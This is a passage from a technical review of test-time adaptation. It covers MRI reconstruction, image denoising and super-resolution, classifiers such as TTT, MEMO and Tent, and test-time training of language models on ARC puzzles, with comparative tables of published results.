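| Extra bright spot | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 89.1 |
| Stretched ring | 51.6 | 50.0 | 87.5 | 73.4 |

The spot appeared to the lower right of the ring on all four days, and may be material leaving the black hole in a jet. The few ordinary simulations with higher estimates had spots scattered across the image, a sign of uncertainty. The stretching result is inconclusive because the telescope can hardly detect stretching. The first paper had found the 6 April observation ordinary overall, so an image can pass a general check and still look unusual on a specific one. A high strength doesn't prove that the named flaw is the right explanation, and PIVOT tests only flaws that someone has thought of. Each flaw requires training a new diffusion model, which took 2.5 hours on an Nvidia A100.

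### Deciding whether to adapt

None of these papers uses its check to decide whether to adapt a network to a given input. The two-copy test is the most natural candidate for this, since it needs one measurement and a set of familiar ones. But detecting a mismatch doesn't mean adaptation will fix it. The simulated black holes with faint spots were mismatched, and adaptation still failed to recover the spots.

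Repeating the test after adaptation would also be too lenient, because the network would already have trained on y. Adapting on y⁻ alone and scoring the result against y⁺ would be fairer, though the score would still not measure errors in the null space.

SRTTA, the super-resolution method for streams of photographs, adapts only to photographs that its classifier labels as damaged. But the classifier identifies only the type of damage, so its output doesn't show whether adaptation improved a photograph.

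## Is adaptation better than training from scratch or on broader data?

Even when researchers can't check whether adaptation improved a particular image, they can compare its average results with those of two alternatives. Zero-shot restoration trains a network from scratch on the test image alone. Broad training happens before testing and uses data varied enough that fewer test images are unfamiliar.

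### Starting from scratch

Mansour and colleagues compared TTT-MIM, which adapts a denoiser pretrained on photographs, with Self2Self, Deep Image Prior and Zero-Shot Noise2Noise. Two of the same researchers developed Zero-Shot Noise2Noise, which splits the noisy image into two half-size copies and trains a small network to predict one from the other. The table gives PSNR in decibels, averaged over ten images per row.

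| Test images | TTT-MIM | Self2Self | Deep Image Prior | Zero-Shot Noise2Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone photographs (SIDD) | 33.58 | 30.43 | 30.81 | 30.42 |
| Camera photographs (PolyU) | 38.33 | 37.70 | 37.14 | 36.91 |
| Microscope images | 44.70 | 39.19 | 43.25 | 43.45 |
| CT images | 46.05 | 42.82 | 46.35 | 46.65 |
| MRI images | 29.87 | 31.99 | 31.32 | 32.19 |
| Gaussian noise, twice the training variance | 29.65 | 29.61 | 25.81 | 28.90 |
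| Gaussian noise, four times the training variance | 27.35 | 27.20 | 23.67 | 26.51 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 25.86 | 26.07 | 23.35 | 24.30 |
| Poisson noise | 32.91 | 33.21 | 27.54 | 29.40 |
| Average | 34.26 | 33.14 | 32.14 | 33.19 |

Adaptation gives TTT-MIM the best average. Without it, the pretrained network averaged 32.17 dB, a full decibel below two of the zero-shot methods. But the lead is uneven, and on Gaussian noise its margins over Self2Self, 0.04 and 0.15 dB, are too small to mean much with ten images. Picking the best zero-shot method for each row would give an average of 34.10 dB, almost level with TTT-MIM, though a user would need clean images to make that choice.

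On MRI images, all three zero-shot methods beat the adapted network by about 1.5 to 2.3 dB. The MRI images were unfamiliar only in content, and eight gradient steps probably weren't enough to undo what the network had learned from photographs. On CT images, two of the three zero-shot methods also beat it.

Adaptation was 2.8 dB better on phone photographs. Self2Self and Zero-Shot Noise2Noise both handle correlated camera noise poorly. Self2Self was slightly better on salt-and-pepper and Poisson noise, which are independent from pixel to pixel. Pretraining therefore seems to help most when the test images resemble the training images and the noise is too complicated to learn from one image.

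The comparison also depends on settings such as the learning rate. Mansour and colleagues report that Self2Self's default learning rate can produce entirely black outputs for dark images, so the method needs careful tuning on CT and microscope images. On the microscope images, its outputs scored only 0.09 dB higher than the noisy inputs.

Training from scratch on a collection of noisy images also did worse than adaptation, except when the collection was very large. Neighbor2Neighbor, which learns to predict one shrunken copy of a noisy image from another, scored 32.15 dB on 48 microscope images, worse than the noisy images themselves (39.72 dB). TTT-MIM, adapted to the same images, scored 45.53 dB. Neighbor2Neighbor beat TTT-MIM only on 12,000 photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, by 0.14 dB.

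### One network for two kinds of data

If a network does badly on brain scans because it trained only on knees, the obvious remedy is to add brain scans to the training set. In a 2022 study, Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues tested whether one U-Net could handle both the old and new kinds of scan. For each of four changes in the scans, they trained it on mixtures with different proportions of the two kinds. As the share of new scans rose, the U-Net's score on them improved while its score on the old ones held steady. The right proportion roughly closed the performance gap.

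The U-Net therefore had enough capacity for both kinds of scan and lacked only suitable training examples. This experiment used clean scans of the new kind, which adaptation doesn't need.

The result wasn't guaranteed. Lin and Heckel (2023), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, point out that a simple estimator trained on two kinds of data can do worse on each than one trained on that kind alone. In the earlier shrinkage example, the best multiplier for noise variance s² is a = 1/(1 + s²). Training on equal numbers of signals with noise variances 0.1 and 1.0 gives a = 1/1.55 = 0.645. The error is then 0.168 on the weak noise, where the best possible is 0.091, and 0.542 on the strong noise, where the best possible is 0.5.

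A nonlinear estimator can avoid this compromise by measuring the noise first. The multiplier that test-time adaptation found in that example depends only on the observation, so a network trained on both noise levels could learn to compute it in a single pass, without gradient steps.

Lin and Heckel trained U-Nets, VarNets and vision transformers on pairs of MRI data types: knees and brains, two knee contrasts, and scans from weak and strong magnets. One network trained on both types performed as well as two networks trained on one type each, even with half as many training images in total. For the U-Net, this also held when one type was about ten times rarer than the other. The classical method with a wavelet prior, however, needed different settings for different scans. A prior weight of 0.01 was better than 0.001 on one kind of knee scan (SSIM 0.792 against 0.788) and worse on another (0.602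 against 0.609).

### Thirteen collections of scans

Lin and Heckel then trained large networks on 413,000 slices from 13 collections, covering several body parts, scanner makers and magnet strengths, and tested them on four other collections. On the familiar fastMRI scans, these networks did as well as networks trained only on fastMRI. The table gives VarNet's results in LPIPS, where lower is better. The first column of scores is for whichever fastMRI-trained network did better, the one trained on knees or the one trained on brains.

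| Unseen test scans | Trained on fastMRI | Trained on 13 collections | Trained on the test kind | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains, side view (CC-359) | 0.251 | 0.173 | 0.161 | 87% |
| Various body parts (Stanford 2D) | 0.241 | 0.228 | 0.226 | 87% |
| Knees (older New York University data) | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.193 | 38% |
| Brains, new contrast, 0.3 tesla (M4Raw) | 0.273 | 0.269 | 0.219 | 7% |

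The percentages are rough. The Stanford 2D collection has only about 2,000 slices, so the network trained on it may be a weak reference.

The best result also came on the most familiar test data. The 13 training collections already included CC-359 brains, sliced along two other directions. They also included scans from the 0.3 tesla machine with other contrasts, but those barely helped with the new contrast. Lin and Heckel found that the network did better the more closely a test set resembled its nearest training images.

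Training for too long can also make a network worse on unfamiliar inputs. A U-Net trained on one type of brain scan improved on knee scans for about 15 passes through its data, then got worse on them while still improving slightly on brain scans. This matters for judging adaptation because a network trained past that point has a larger gap to close, and stopping earlier would have prevented part of it.

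Fine-tuning had a similar drawback. When Lin and Heckel fine-tuned a broadly trained network on one of the four unseen collections, it improved on that collection but got worse on all the other data. Resetting the network after each image, as most adaptation methods do, avoids this.

### Random damage for super-resolution

For photographs, researchers can generate variety instead of collecting it. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Practical Degradation Model for Deep Blind Image Super-Resolution*, shrank clean photographs while adding

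- two Gaussian blurs of random width, one of them often elongated,
- Gaussian noise, and sometimes simulated camera noise, and
- JPEG compression, often twice.

BSRNet's training images were shrunk by a randomly chosen method, and the degradation steps were applied in shuffled order, except that JPEG compression always came last. The table compares BSRNet with RRDB, which has the same architecture but was trained only on images shrunk with bicubic interpolation. The scores are PSNR in decibels for fourfold enlargement.

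| Damage | RRDB | BSRNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic shrinking only | 30.89 | 29.07 | −1.8 |
| Elongated blur | 25.66 | 27.76 | +2.1 |
| Elongated blur and JPEG | 26.70 | 27.59 | +0.9 |
| The random recipe itself | 24.03 | 25.67 | +1.6 |

Training on more varied data hurt performance here, though not in MRI. This is probably because the exact degradation can't be determined from a photograph, while MRI software has a record of which frequencies the scanner skipped. *Learning a Single Convolutional Super-Resolution Network for Multiple Degradations* (2017) shows that shifting the clean image one pixel left and the blur kernel one pixel right produces the same small photograph. A network that isn't given the kernel can't distinguish such cases, so it averages the possible answers and produces a blurry image.

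Zhang and colleagues argue that the loss on bicubic images is acceptable because real photographs rarely have that kind of damage.

### Shifts that broad training misses

Networks trained on broad data are often tested on images similar to their training data. The test set in *A Closer Look at Blind Super-Resolution* (2022), for instance, combines the same types of damage that its networks trained on, so it measures how well a network handles different combinations of familiar damage but not how well it handles damage the designers hadn't thought of.

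Broad training works well when a test image is familiar except for a small change. Lin and Heckel trained networks on brain scans from patients without visible disease and tested them on scans with abnormalities. Within the abnormal regions, these networks scored as well on average as networks that had also trained on diseased brains, even when the abnormality covered less than 1% of the image. The researchers suggest that the networks learn small local patterns that healthy tissue also contains. Among the hardest small abnormalities, however, each type of network did better on some.

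A network trained on conditions on either side of the test condition still did worse than one trained on the test condition itself. A U-Net trained on twofold, fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold acceleration reached an SSIM of 0.912 on threefold scans. The best network trained on a single other acceleration scored 0.906, and one trained on threefold scans scored 0.921, so training on several accelerations closed 40% of the gap. Outside the training range, a larger network may not help either, as the enlarged restorer in *UniRestorer++* showed.

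### Supplying the physics and then adapting

The Reconstruct Anything Model (RAM) of Terris and colleagues combines broad training with adaptation. It has 36 million parameters and receives the operator A and the noise strength along with the measurement y. It first computes a rough image u with the lowest value of

λ‖Au − y‖² + ‖u − Aᵀy‖²

where Aᵀ, as in the diffusion methods, maps measurements back to pixels. At several later points, the network turns its internal features into a rough image and applies A and then Aᵀ to it. Learned filters combine the result with Aᵀy, which lets the network compare what its current estimate would have produced with what the instrument recorded.

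Giving the network the physics operator made a large difference. On motion-blurred photographs with weak noise, RAM scored 30.78 dB, while the network it was built on, trained identically but without the operator, scored 22.99 dB.

Terris and colleagues trained RAM on photographs, brain MRI and chest CT for tasks including denoising, deblurring, super-resolution and filling in missing pixels. Training one network on several tasks did little harm. Compared with networks trained on a single task, a version trained on three tasks scored 0.04 dB lower in deblurring and 0.11 dB lower in filling in pixels, but 1.2 dB higher in super-resolution.

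RAM also handled some unfamiliar operators well. It had trained on simulated MRI with a single coil, yet it scored 35.62 dB on eightfold accelerated scans with 15 simulated coils. A network that repeats its main computation eight times was only 0.4 dB better. The paper also reports success on CT with an unfamiliar type of noise, but the PSNR and SSIM are identical to those for CT with familiar noise, so one pair of scores is probably a copying error.

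Two tests on satellite photographs showed RAM's limits. In the first, a form of compressed sensing, the operator flipped the sign of random pixels, applied a sine transform and kept a quarter of the results. In the second, demosaicing, it recorded only one colour per pixel. Terris and colleagues fine-tuned RAM on measurements of 1, 10 or 100 satellite photographs, with no clean versions in the loss, and scored it on a separate test set. The table gives PSNR in decibels. DRUNet is the denoiser that RAM's design builds on, and DPIR+ is a plug-and-play method.

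| Method | Compressed sensing | Demosaicing |
|---|---|---|
| RAM, not fine-tuned | 22.50 | 29.49 |
| RAM, fine-tuned on 1 image | 30.40 | 33.89 |
| RAM, fine-tuned on 10 images | 32.29 | 34.73 |
| RAM, fine-tuned on 100 images | 33.57 | 35.10 |
| DRUNet from random parameters, 1 image | 21.20 | 21.28 |
| DRUNet pretrained as a denoiser, 1 image | 19.44 | 25.57 |
| DPIR+ | 31.29 | 32.84 |

Before fine-tuning, RAM was almost 9 dB behind DPIR+ in compressed sensing, although it received the correct operator. Having the operator isn't enough if the network has never learned to use that kind of operator. Fine-tuning on one image improved RAM by 7.9 dB, compared with 11.1 dB for 100 images.

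The table also shows that adapting RAM beat training DRUNet from scratch by 9.2 and 12.6 dB when only a single image was available. Pretraining DRUNet only as a denoiser helped with demosaicing but hurt in compressed sensing, so the choice of pretraining tasks mattered as much as whether the network was pretrained at all.

These scores are somewhat inflated, because Terris and colleagues used clean images to choose the best point in each fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning on one image took 43 seconds for compressed sensing and 60 seconds for demosaicing. The test photographs were different, so this is more like setting up a new instrument once than adapting to every picture.

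### BAM

*BAM! Bayesian Anything Model* (Spagnoletti, Kemajou Mbakam and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor to RAM built from RAM's parameters. RAM is designed to produce a single image close to the average of the plausible ones, which tends to be smooth. BAM produces individual plausible images. It starts from random pixels, as a diffusion model does, but needs only three network runs.

BAM's images are sharper but often further from the true pixels. On deblurred photographs from the standard DIV2K dataset, it scored 24.48 dB and an LPIPS of 0.35, compared with RAM's 25.63 dB and 0.43.

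Spagnoletti and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on each target collection, which took 16 hours on two Nvidia H100 graphics cards for BAM. With 80% of the pixels missing, fine-tuning raised RAM from 23.52 to 27.61 dB on DIV2K and from 25.55 to 32.40 dB on faces. BAM, which had already trained on that task and both collections, gained only 0.07 dB on faces and lost 0.95 dB on DIV2K. Fine-tuning noticeably improved BAM on animal faces and bedrooms, which weren't in its training data. Adaptation therefore helps less when broad training has already covered the task and the images.

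BAM doesn't detect unfamiliar inputs. Spagnoletti and colleagues warn that under a strong shift it can return unreliable results without any sign of trouble.

### A comparison at equal cost

None of these studies compares adaptation with broad training using the same amount of computation. Lin and Heckel mention test-time training as a possible remedy that requires a lot of computation, but they don't compare it with their networks.

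A fair test would train one architecture once on narrow data and once on broad data, then test each version with and without adaptation on the same unfamiliar images. It would also include training from scratch and a reference network trained on the target data. Every stopping rule would have to work without clean images. The test would also count the GPU hours for training and for adapting to every image, because which option uses less compute depends on how many images the user has.

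Lin and Heckel's VarNet took 960 GPU hours to train. At the 1.5 to 12.9 minutes per slice that a mismatched VarNet took to adapt in the 2022 study, the same time would be enough to adapt to between about 4,500 and 38,000 slices, or roughly 150 to 1,300 scans of 30 slices each. These figures are only approximate because the networks differed in size and probably ran on different hardware, but a busy hospital would quickly pass 150 scans. Adaptation is much faster for denoising. TTT-MIM takes less than a second per image, so even the 384 GPU hours spent training Lin and Heckel's U-Net would be enough to adapt to at least 1.4 million images.

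The calculation leaves out the cost of the data. Lin and Heckel used public collections of complete scans, and they note that gathering large and diverse sets may be difficult or expensive.

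## Does adapting to one input work for classifiers and language models?

A classifier turns a photograph into a label, such as "dog". Researchers have adapted classifiers to single unlabelled photographs since 2020, often with smaller gains than in MRI. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues say the gains differ because a scanner's measurement contains a lot of information about the image to be reconstructed, while an unlabelled photograph contains none about its label.

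Anyone can name the animal in a photograph of a dog, but the photograph provides no way to check a label. A program can check a restored image against the measurement it came from, whereas no formula turns the word "dog" back into pixels. A classifier's self-supervised loss therefore has to measure performance on some other task, and a gradient step on that loss improves the label only if the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions.

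### Guessing a rotation

The test-time training of Sun and colleagues uses rotation as the other task:

1. The network splits into two branches after its first layers. One branch labels the photograph, and the other guesses how far a program has rotated it.
2. Ordinary training on labelled photographs minimises the sum of both branches' losses.
3. At test time, the program makes randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the one photograph, rotates them, and takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss. These steps change the shared layers.
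4. The unchanged label branch reads the new features and gives a label.

The program then restores the original parameters. An online version takes one step per photograph and keeps the changes for the next one.

Sun and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two collections of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog. CIFAR-10-C has 10 possible labels and ImageNet-C has 1,000. The table gives the percentage of images labeled correctly at the strongest damage, averaged over the 15 kinds.

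| Network | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels only | 65.4 | 13.4 |
| Trained on both tasks, not adapted | 66.7 | 14.4 |
| Adapted to each photograph separately | 69.0 | 16.4 |
| Adapted along a stream of photographs | 79.6 | 33.7 |

Adapting to one photograph raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adapting along a stream of photographs raised it by 13 and 19 points. Every photograph in a stream had the same kind of damage, so the network could learn about that damage from thousands of examples. On ImageNet-C, accuracy was still rising after almost 50,000 photographs.

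Sun and colleagues also tried using the rotation loss to decide when to adapt. The loss was below a threshold for about 80% of test photographs, and most of the misclassified photographs were among the other 20%. Adapting only to those 20% gave nearly the same results as adapting to every photograph, although the researchers hadn't verified this thoroughly.

### Filling in hidden patches

Predicting rotation is a poor task for photographs that look natural at any angle, such as those of aeroplanes in Sun and colleagues' video test. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with filling in hidden parts of the photograph, much as some of the denoising methods do.

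The method starts with a large vision transformer that has learned to reconstruct hidden patches of ImageNet photographs. With that network frozen, a smaller transformer learns to label photographs from its features. At test time, the method hides a random 75% of the patches in each of 128 copies of the photograph and trains the large network for 20 steps to fill them in. The small network then labels the complete photograph, and the method resets the parameters.

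On ImageNet-C at the strongest level of damage, this raised average accuracy from 32.1% to 43.3% and helped with all 15 kinds of damage. Adapting to a single photograph can therefore improve accuracy by much more than the 2 points gained with rotation. However, the networks were very different, and the transformer was far more accurate before adapting.

How the network was trained mattered here, as it did in MRI. Before adaptation, fine-tuning the large transformer for labelling gave slightly better accuracy (34.4%) than freezing it, but fine-tuning worked poorly with adaptation. Gandelsman and colleagues explain that fine-tuning gives the network features useful only for labelling, and that training it to reconstruct a photograph then destroys those features.

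They also object that gradient alignment explains little, because it doesn't identify which tasks have aligned gradients. Their own theory treats a simple linear case. Suppose a clean "photograph" is a pair of numbers with variances 4 and 1, and its label is the first number, so the photograph (2, 1) has the label 2. Damage rotates every photograph by an unknown angle. If the angle is 30 degrees, (2, 1) becomes x̃ = (1.23, 1.87). A fixed model still outputs the first number, which is now 1.23 instead of 2.

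The adapted model estimates the direction in which photographs now vary most. It uses a mixture of the training covariance Σ and the test photograph:

M = (1 − α) · Σ + α · x̃x̃ᵀ

It then measures x̃ along M's main direction. The result is 2.13 with α = 0.5 and 2.24 with α = 1, which ignores the training data. If the damage had turned the photograph the other way, α = 0.5 would have done slightly worse than the fixed model. Gandelsman and colleagues prove only that some α above zero gives a lower error on average.

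In this example, the photograph contains evidence about the damage, and training supplies the link to the label. This is more accurate than saying that an unlabelled photograph holds no information about its label. It also explains why adaptation can help a lot with noise or blur, which affect the whole photograph.

### Normalization, entropy and the need for batches

Two popular methods need no second task. The first corrects batch normalization, a layer that shifts and rescales each internal feature:

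output = (value − μ) / σ

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the training images. Damage changes the features, so the stored values no longer fit, and the program can replace them with values calculated from the test images. From a single photograph, these values reflect its subject as much as its damage. A common compromise gives the photograph a small weight:

μ = (16/17) · μ from training + (1/17) · μ from the photograph

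The second method lowers the entropy of the network's predictions:

H = −Σ p · log p

Here p is the probability the network gives to each label. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, so lowering it makes the network more confident. With one photograph and two labels, this can't correct a mistake. If the network gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, a small step raises the probability of "cat", whichever animal is in the picture. Tent, the best-known method of this kind, therefore adapts to batches of photographs, often 64 at a time, and changes only the normalization layers. Confident predictions are more often correct, so an adjustment that lowers entropy across the whole batch can correct some of the doubtful ones.

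*MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) uses entropy to adapt a network to a single photograph. It makes up to 64 altered copies, for example with changed colours or slight distortions, and averages the network's probabilities over them. It then takes one gradient step on all the parameters to lower the entropy of this average, and labels the original photograph with the updated network. If the network gives "dog" probabilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 on three copies, the average is 0.7, so the step pushes the network towards "dog" even though it predicted "cat" for the first copy.

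Averaging the predictions before calculating the entropy is essential. If one copy gives "dog" 0.99 and another gives "cat" 0.99, each prediction has an entropy of 0.06, but their average has the highest possible entropy for two labels, 0.69. The network can lower the entropy of the average only by making its predictions for the copies agree.

The next table compares methods on one vision transformer. ImageNet-R contains drawings, cartoons and origami, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that popular classifiers often misclassify. All the scores measure errors, so lower is better.

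| Method | Test photographs used at once | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| Averaging over copies, no training | 1 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 68.9 |
| New normalization values | 1 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 74.4 |
| MEMO | 1 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 |
| New normalization values | 256 | 44.3 | 51.0 | 78.3 |
| Tent, along a stream | 64 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 82.1 |

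MEMO did better than the batch methods on all three collections. But on ImageNet-C with ResNet-50, an older network, Tent lowered the error score from 76.7 to 54.4, while MEMO lowered it only to 69.9. Batch methods help most when the photographs share a fault. The photographs in ImageNet-A have no common fault, and both batch methods made the transformer worse on them.

The row for averaging without training is an important control. On ImageNet-A, averaging alone did better than MEMO. On CIFAR-10-C, it lowered another network's error rate, averaged over all strengths of damage, from 22.5% to 19.9%, and adding the gradient step lowered it only to 19.6%. Much of the improvement that looks like adaptation can therefore come from viewing the photograph several ways.

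MEMO took about 1 second per photograph with 64 copies and 0.1 seconds with four. When Zhang and colleagues let the changes to the network accumulate over many photographs, it tended to give every photograph the same label with full confidence.

### Natural shifts

Artificial damage is an easier test of adaptation than natural shifts. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues report that Miller and others found adapting classifiers did not help on several natural shifts. The results are only slightly better on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to match CIFAR-10 as closely as possible. The rotation network's error rate was 8.1% on the original test set and 16.7% on the new one, and adaptation lowered the error rate on the new set to 15.9%. MEMO lowered another network's error rate on the new set from 18.4% to 14.7%, but averaging predictions over copies of each image, without adapting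 the network, reached 14.8%.

The masked-autoencoder method made larger gains on some natural images. Accuracy rose from 15.3% to 21.3% on ImageNet-A and from 31.3% to 38.9% on ImageNet-R. On American yearbook portraits, where the network had to identify gender in photographs taken later than its training data, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The method can therefore improve accuracy on natural images, but the size of the gain is hard to predict.

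Newer classifiers often build on CLIP, which turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers. To label a photograph, they compare it with a short text for each label and pick the closest. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 adaptation methods in one codebase. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of these methods. Fine-grained collections have narrow categories, such as aircraft models or flower species.

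| Method | What changes at test time | Natural shifts | Fine-grained | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Nothing | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| TPT | Adjustable words in the label texts | 59.9 | 65.0 | 25.6 |
| TPS | A small shift to each label's numbers | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| ZERO | Nothing (confident copies vote) | 60.9 | 64.1 | 23.0 |
| OnZeta | Statistics from earlier photographs | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |
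| DeYO | Normalization layers | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |

A different method does best in each column. Methods that keep information from earlier photographs do best on fine-grained categories, probably because one photograph can't show what the other categories look like. Methods that adjust normalization layers do best on damaged photographs, which fits the idea that damage changes the features' statistics.

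Only part of TPS's gain on natural shifts comes from correcting a mismatch. TPS also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 66.7% to 70.3%, so the accuracy gap between ordinary and shifted images shrank only from 9.5 to 7.3 points.

Huang and colleagues then varied the number of gradient steps and the number of altered copies separately. Taking 20 gradient steps instead of one raised TPT's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. Using more altered copies with a single step raised accuracy by 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS. ZERO, which takes no gradient steps, beat TPT on natural shifts, so a large part of the benefit comes from the copies. Without a reset between photographs, TPT's accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 photographs and ended near 3%, because early mistakes became training targets for later updates.

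### Labelling every pixel

Semantic segmentation, which assigns a label to each pixel, lies between classification and restoration. The network makes thousands of predictions for one photograph and can use the reliable ones to correct others. In *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation for Segmentation*, Janouskova, Shor and colleagues (2024) compared six methods that start afresh on each image. They left out methods that rely on batch normalization because modern transformers usually use layer normalization, which already calculates its statistics from the test image.

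Their main network had learned to segment street scenes from a video game. The researchers chose each method's settings on 40 game images with artificial damage, so they didn't tune them on the real test photographs. The score was intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area they cover together. On the damaged game images, the average IoU per image rose from

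- 35.2% to 35.6% with entropy minimisation,
- 35.2% to 37.2% with pseudo-labelling, in which the network trains on its own most confident predictions, and
- 35.2% to 38.7% with mask refinement, in which a second network cleans up the predicted regions and the first trains on the result.

Entropy minimisation improved results on images that the network already segmented well and worsened them on images it segmented badly, as one would expect from a loss that makes the network more confident in its current predictions.

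On five sets of real street photographs, pseudo-labelling raised the average IoU per image by between 1.5 and 3.7 points. Mask refinement also raised this average on all five sets, but it lowered the standard IoU, which pools all the pixels in a set, on three of them. No single choice of settings worked across all kinds and strengths of damage, and at the strongest level many methods helped little or made results worse. Janouskova and colleagues suggest choosing the method and settings separately for each image.

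### Examples inside one prompt

A language model's input can contain correct answers, such as when a user writes several solved examples into the prompt before an unsolved one. Normally the model uses the examples without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) also trains the model on these examples.

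Their main test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. For each puzzle, the program does the following:

1. Hide the output of one solved pair and ask the model to predict it from the other pairs. Repeat this for every pair.
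2. Multiply these exercises by rotating and mirroring the grids, swapping colours and changing the order of the pairs, up to 250 exercises.
3. Train a small low-rank addition to the model's parameters on them.
4. Solve several transformed versions of the real puzzle, undo the transformations and let the answers vote.
5. Discard the addition.

On 80 puzzles, a model with 1 billion parameters solved 5% before this training and 29% after it. Leaving out the transformations cut the adapted model's score by 55%, and training on the pairs one at a time, instead of as small puzzles, cut it by 38%. On the full set of 400 public puzzles, a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 18.3% to 47.1%, though the second figure reflects both the training and the voting. A stronger starting model reached 53.0%, and combining it with a system that writes programs gave 61.9%, close to the human average of 60.2%.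 The combined system scored 47.5% on puzzles that the organisers keep unpublished. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the unpublished puzzles differ more from the training data, and they also warn that the base model may have seen the public puzzles during its original training.

The method also helped with ordinary text. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, training on ten solved examples per task raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. Accuracy rose by at least 2 points on twelve tasks and fell by at least that much on two. On evaluating true-or-false expressions, it fell from 85.7% to 80.4%, perhaps because that task requires step-by-step calculation more than recognising a pattern.

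These results don't contradict the explanation from MRI, because the solved pairs let the program compare a predicted grid with the right one, and an unlabelled photograph comes with no right answer to compare against. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) makes the related point that test-time training on ARC tries to do more than adjust to an unfamiliar kind of input, because it tries to infer a new rule from a few pairs.

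Later work on ARC also used this idea. Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated the puzzles as images, trained a vision model from scratch and adapted it to each new puzzle. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a broad move from fixed solvers to ones that learn or search on each puzzle. The approach has also spread to models that take both images and text. *Test-Time Warmup for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) cites the ARC work as an inspiration.

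The 2024 scores are now history. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, already scored 82.8% in Akyürek and colleagues' own comparison.

Fine-tuning for each problem is slow. In MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning*, Akyürek says that a query that normally takes under a minute might take five or ten minutes, so the method makes sense only for very hard tasks. That time can also be used for longer reasoning or many attempts at an answer, without changing any of the model's parameters. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this test-time scaling and distinguishes it from test-time learning, which changes the model's state.

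The two can be combined when a problem comes with no solved examples. The model attempts the problem many times, treats its most common answer as correct and trains on it. This has the same weakness as entropy minimisation, because a model that usually makes the same mistake will train itself to make that mistake more often.
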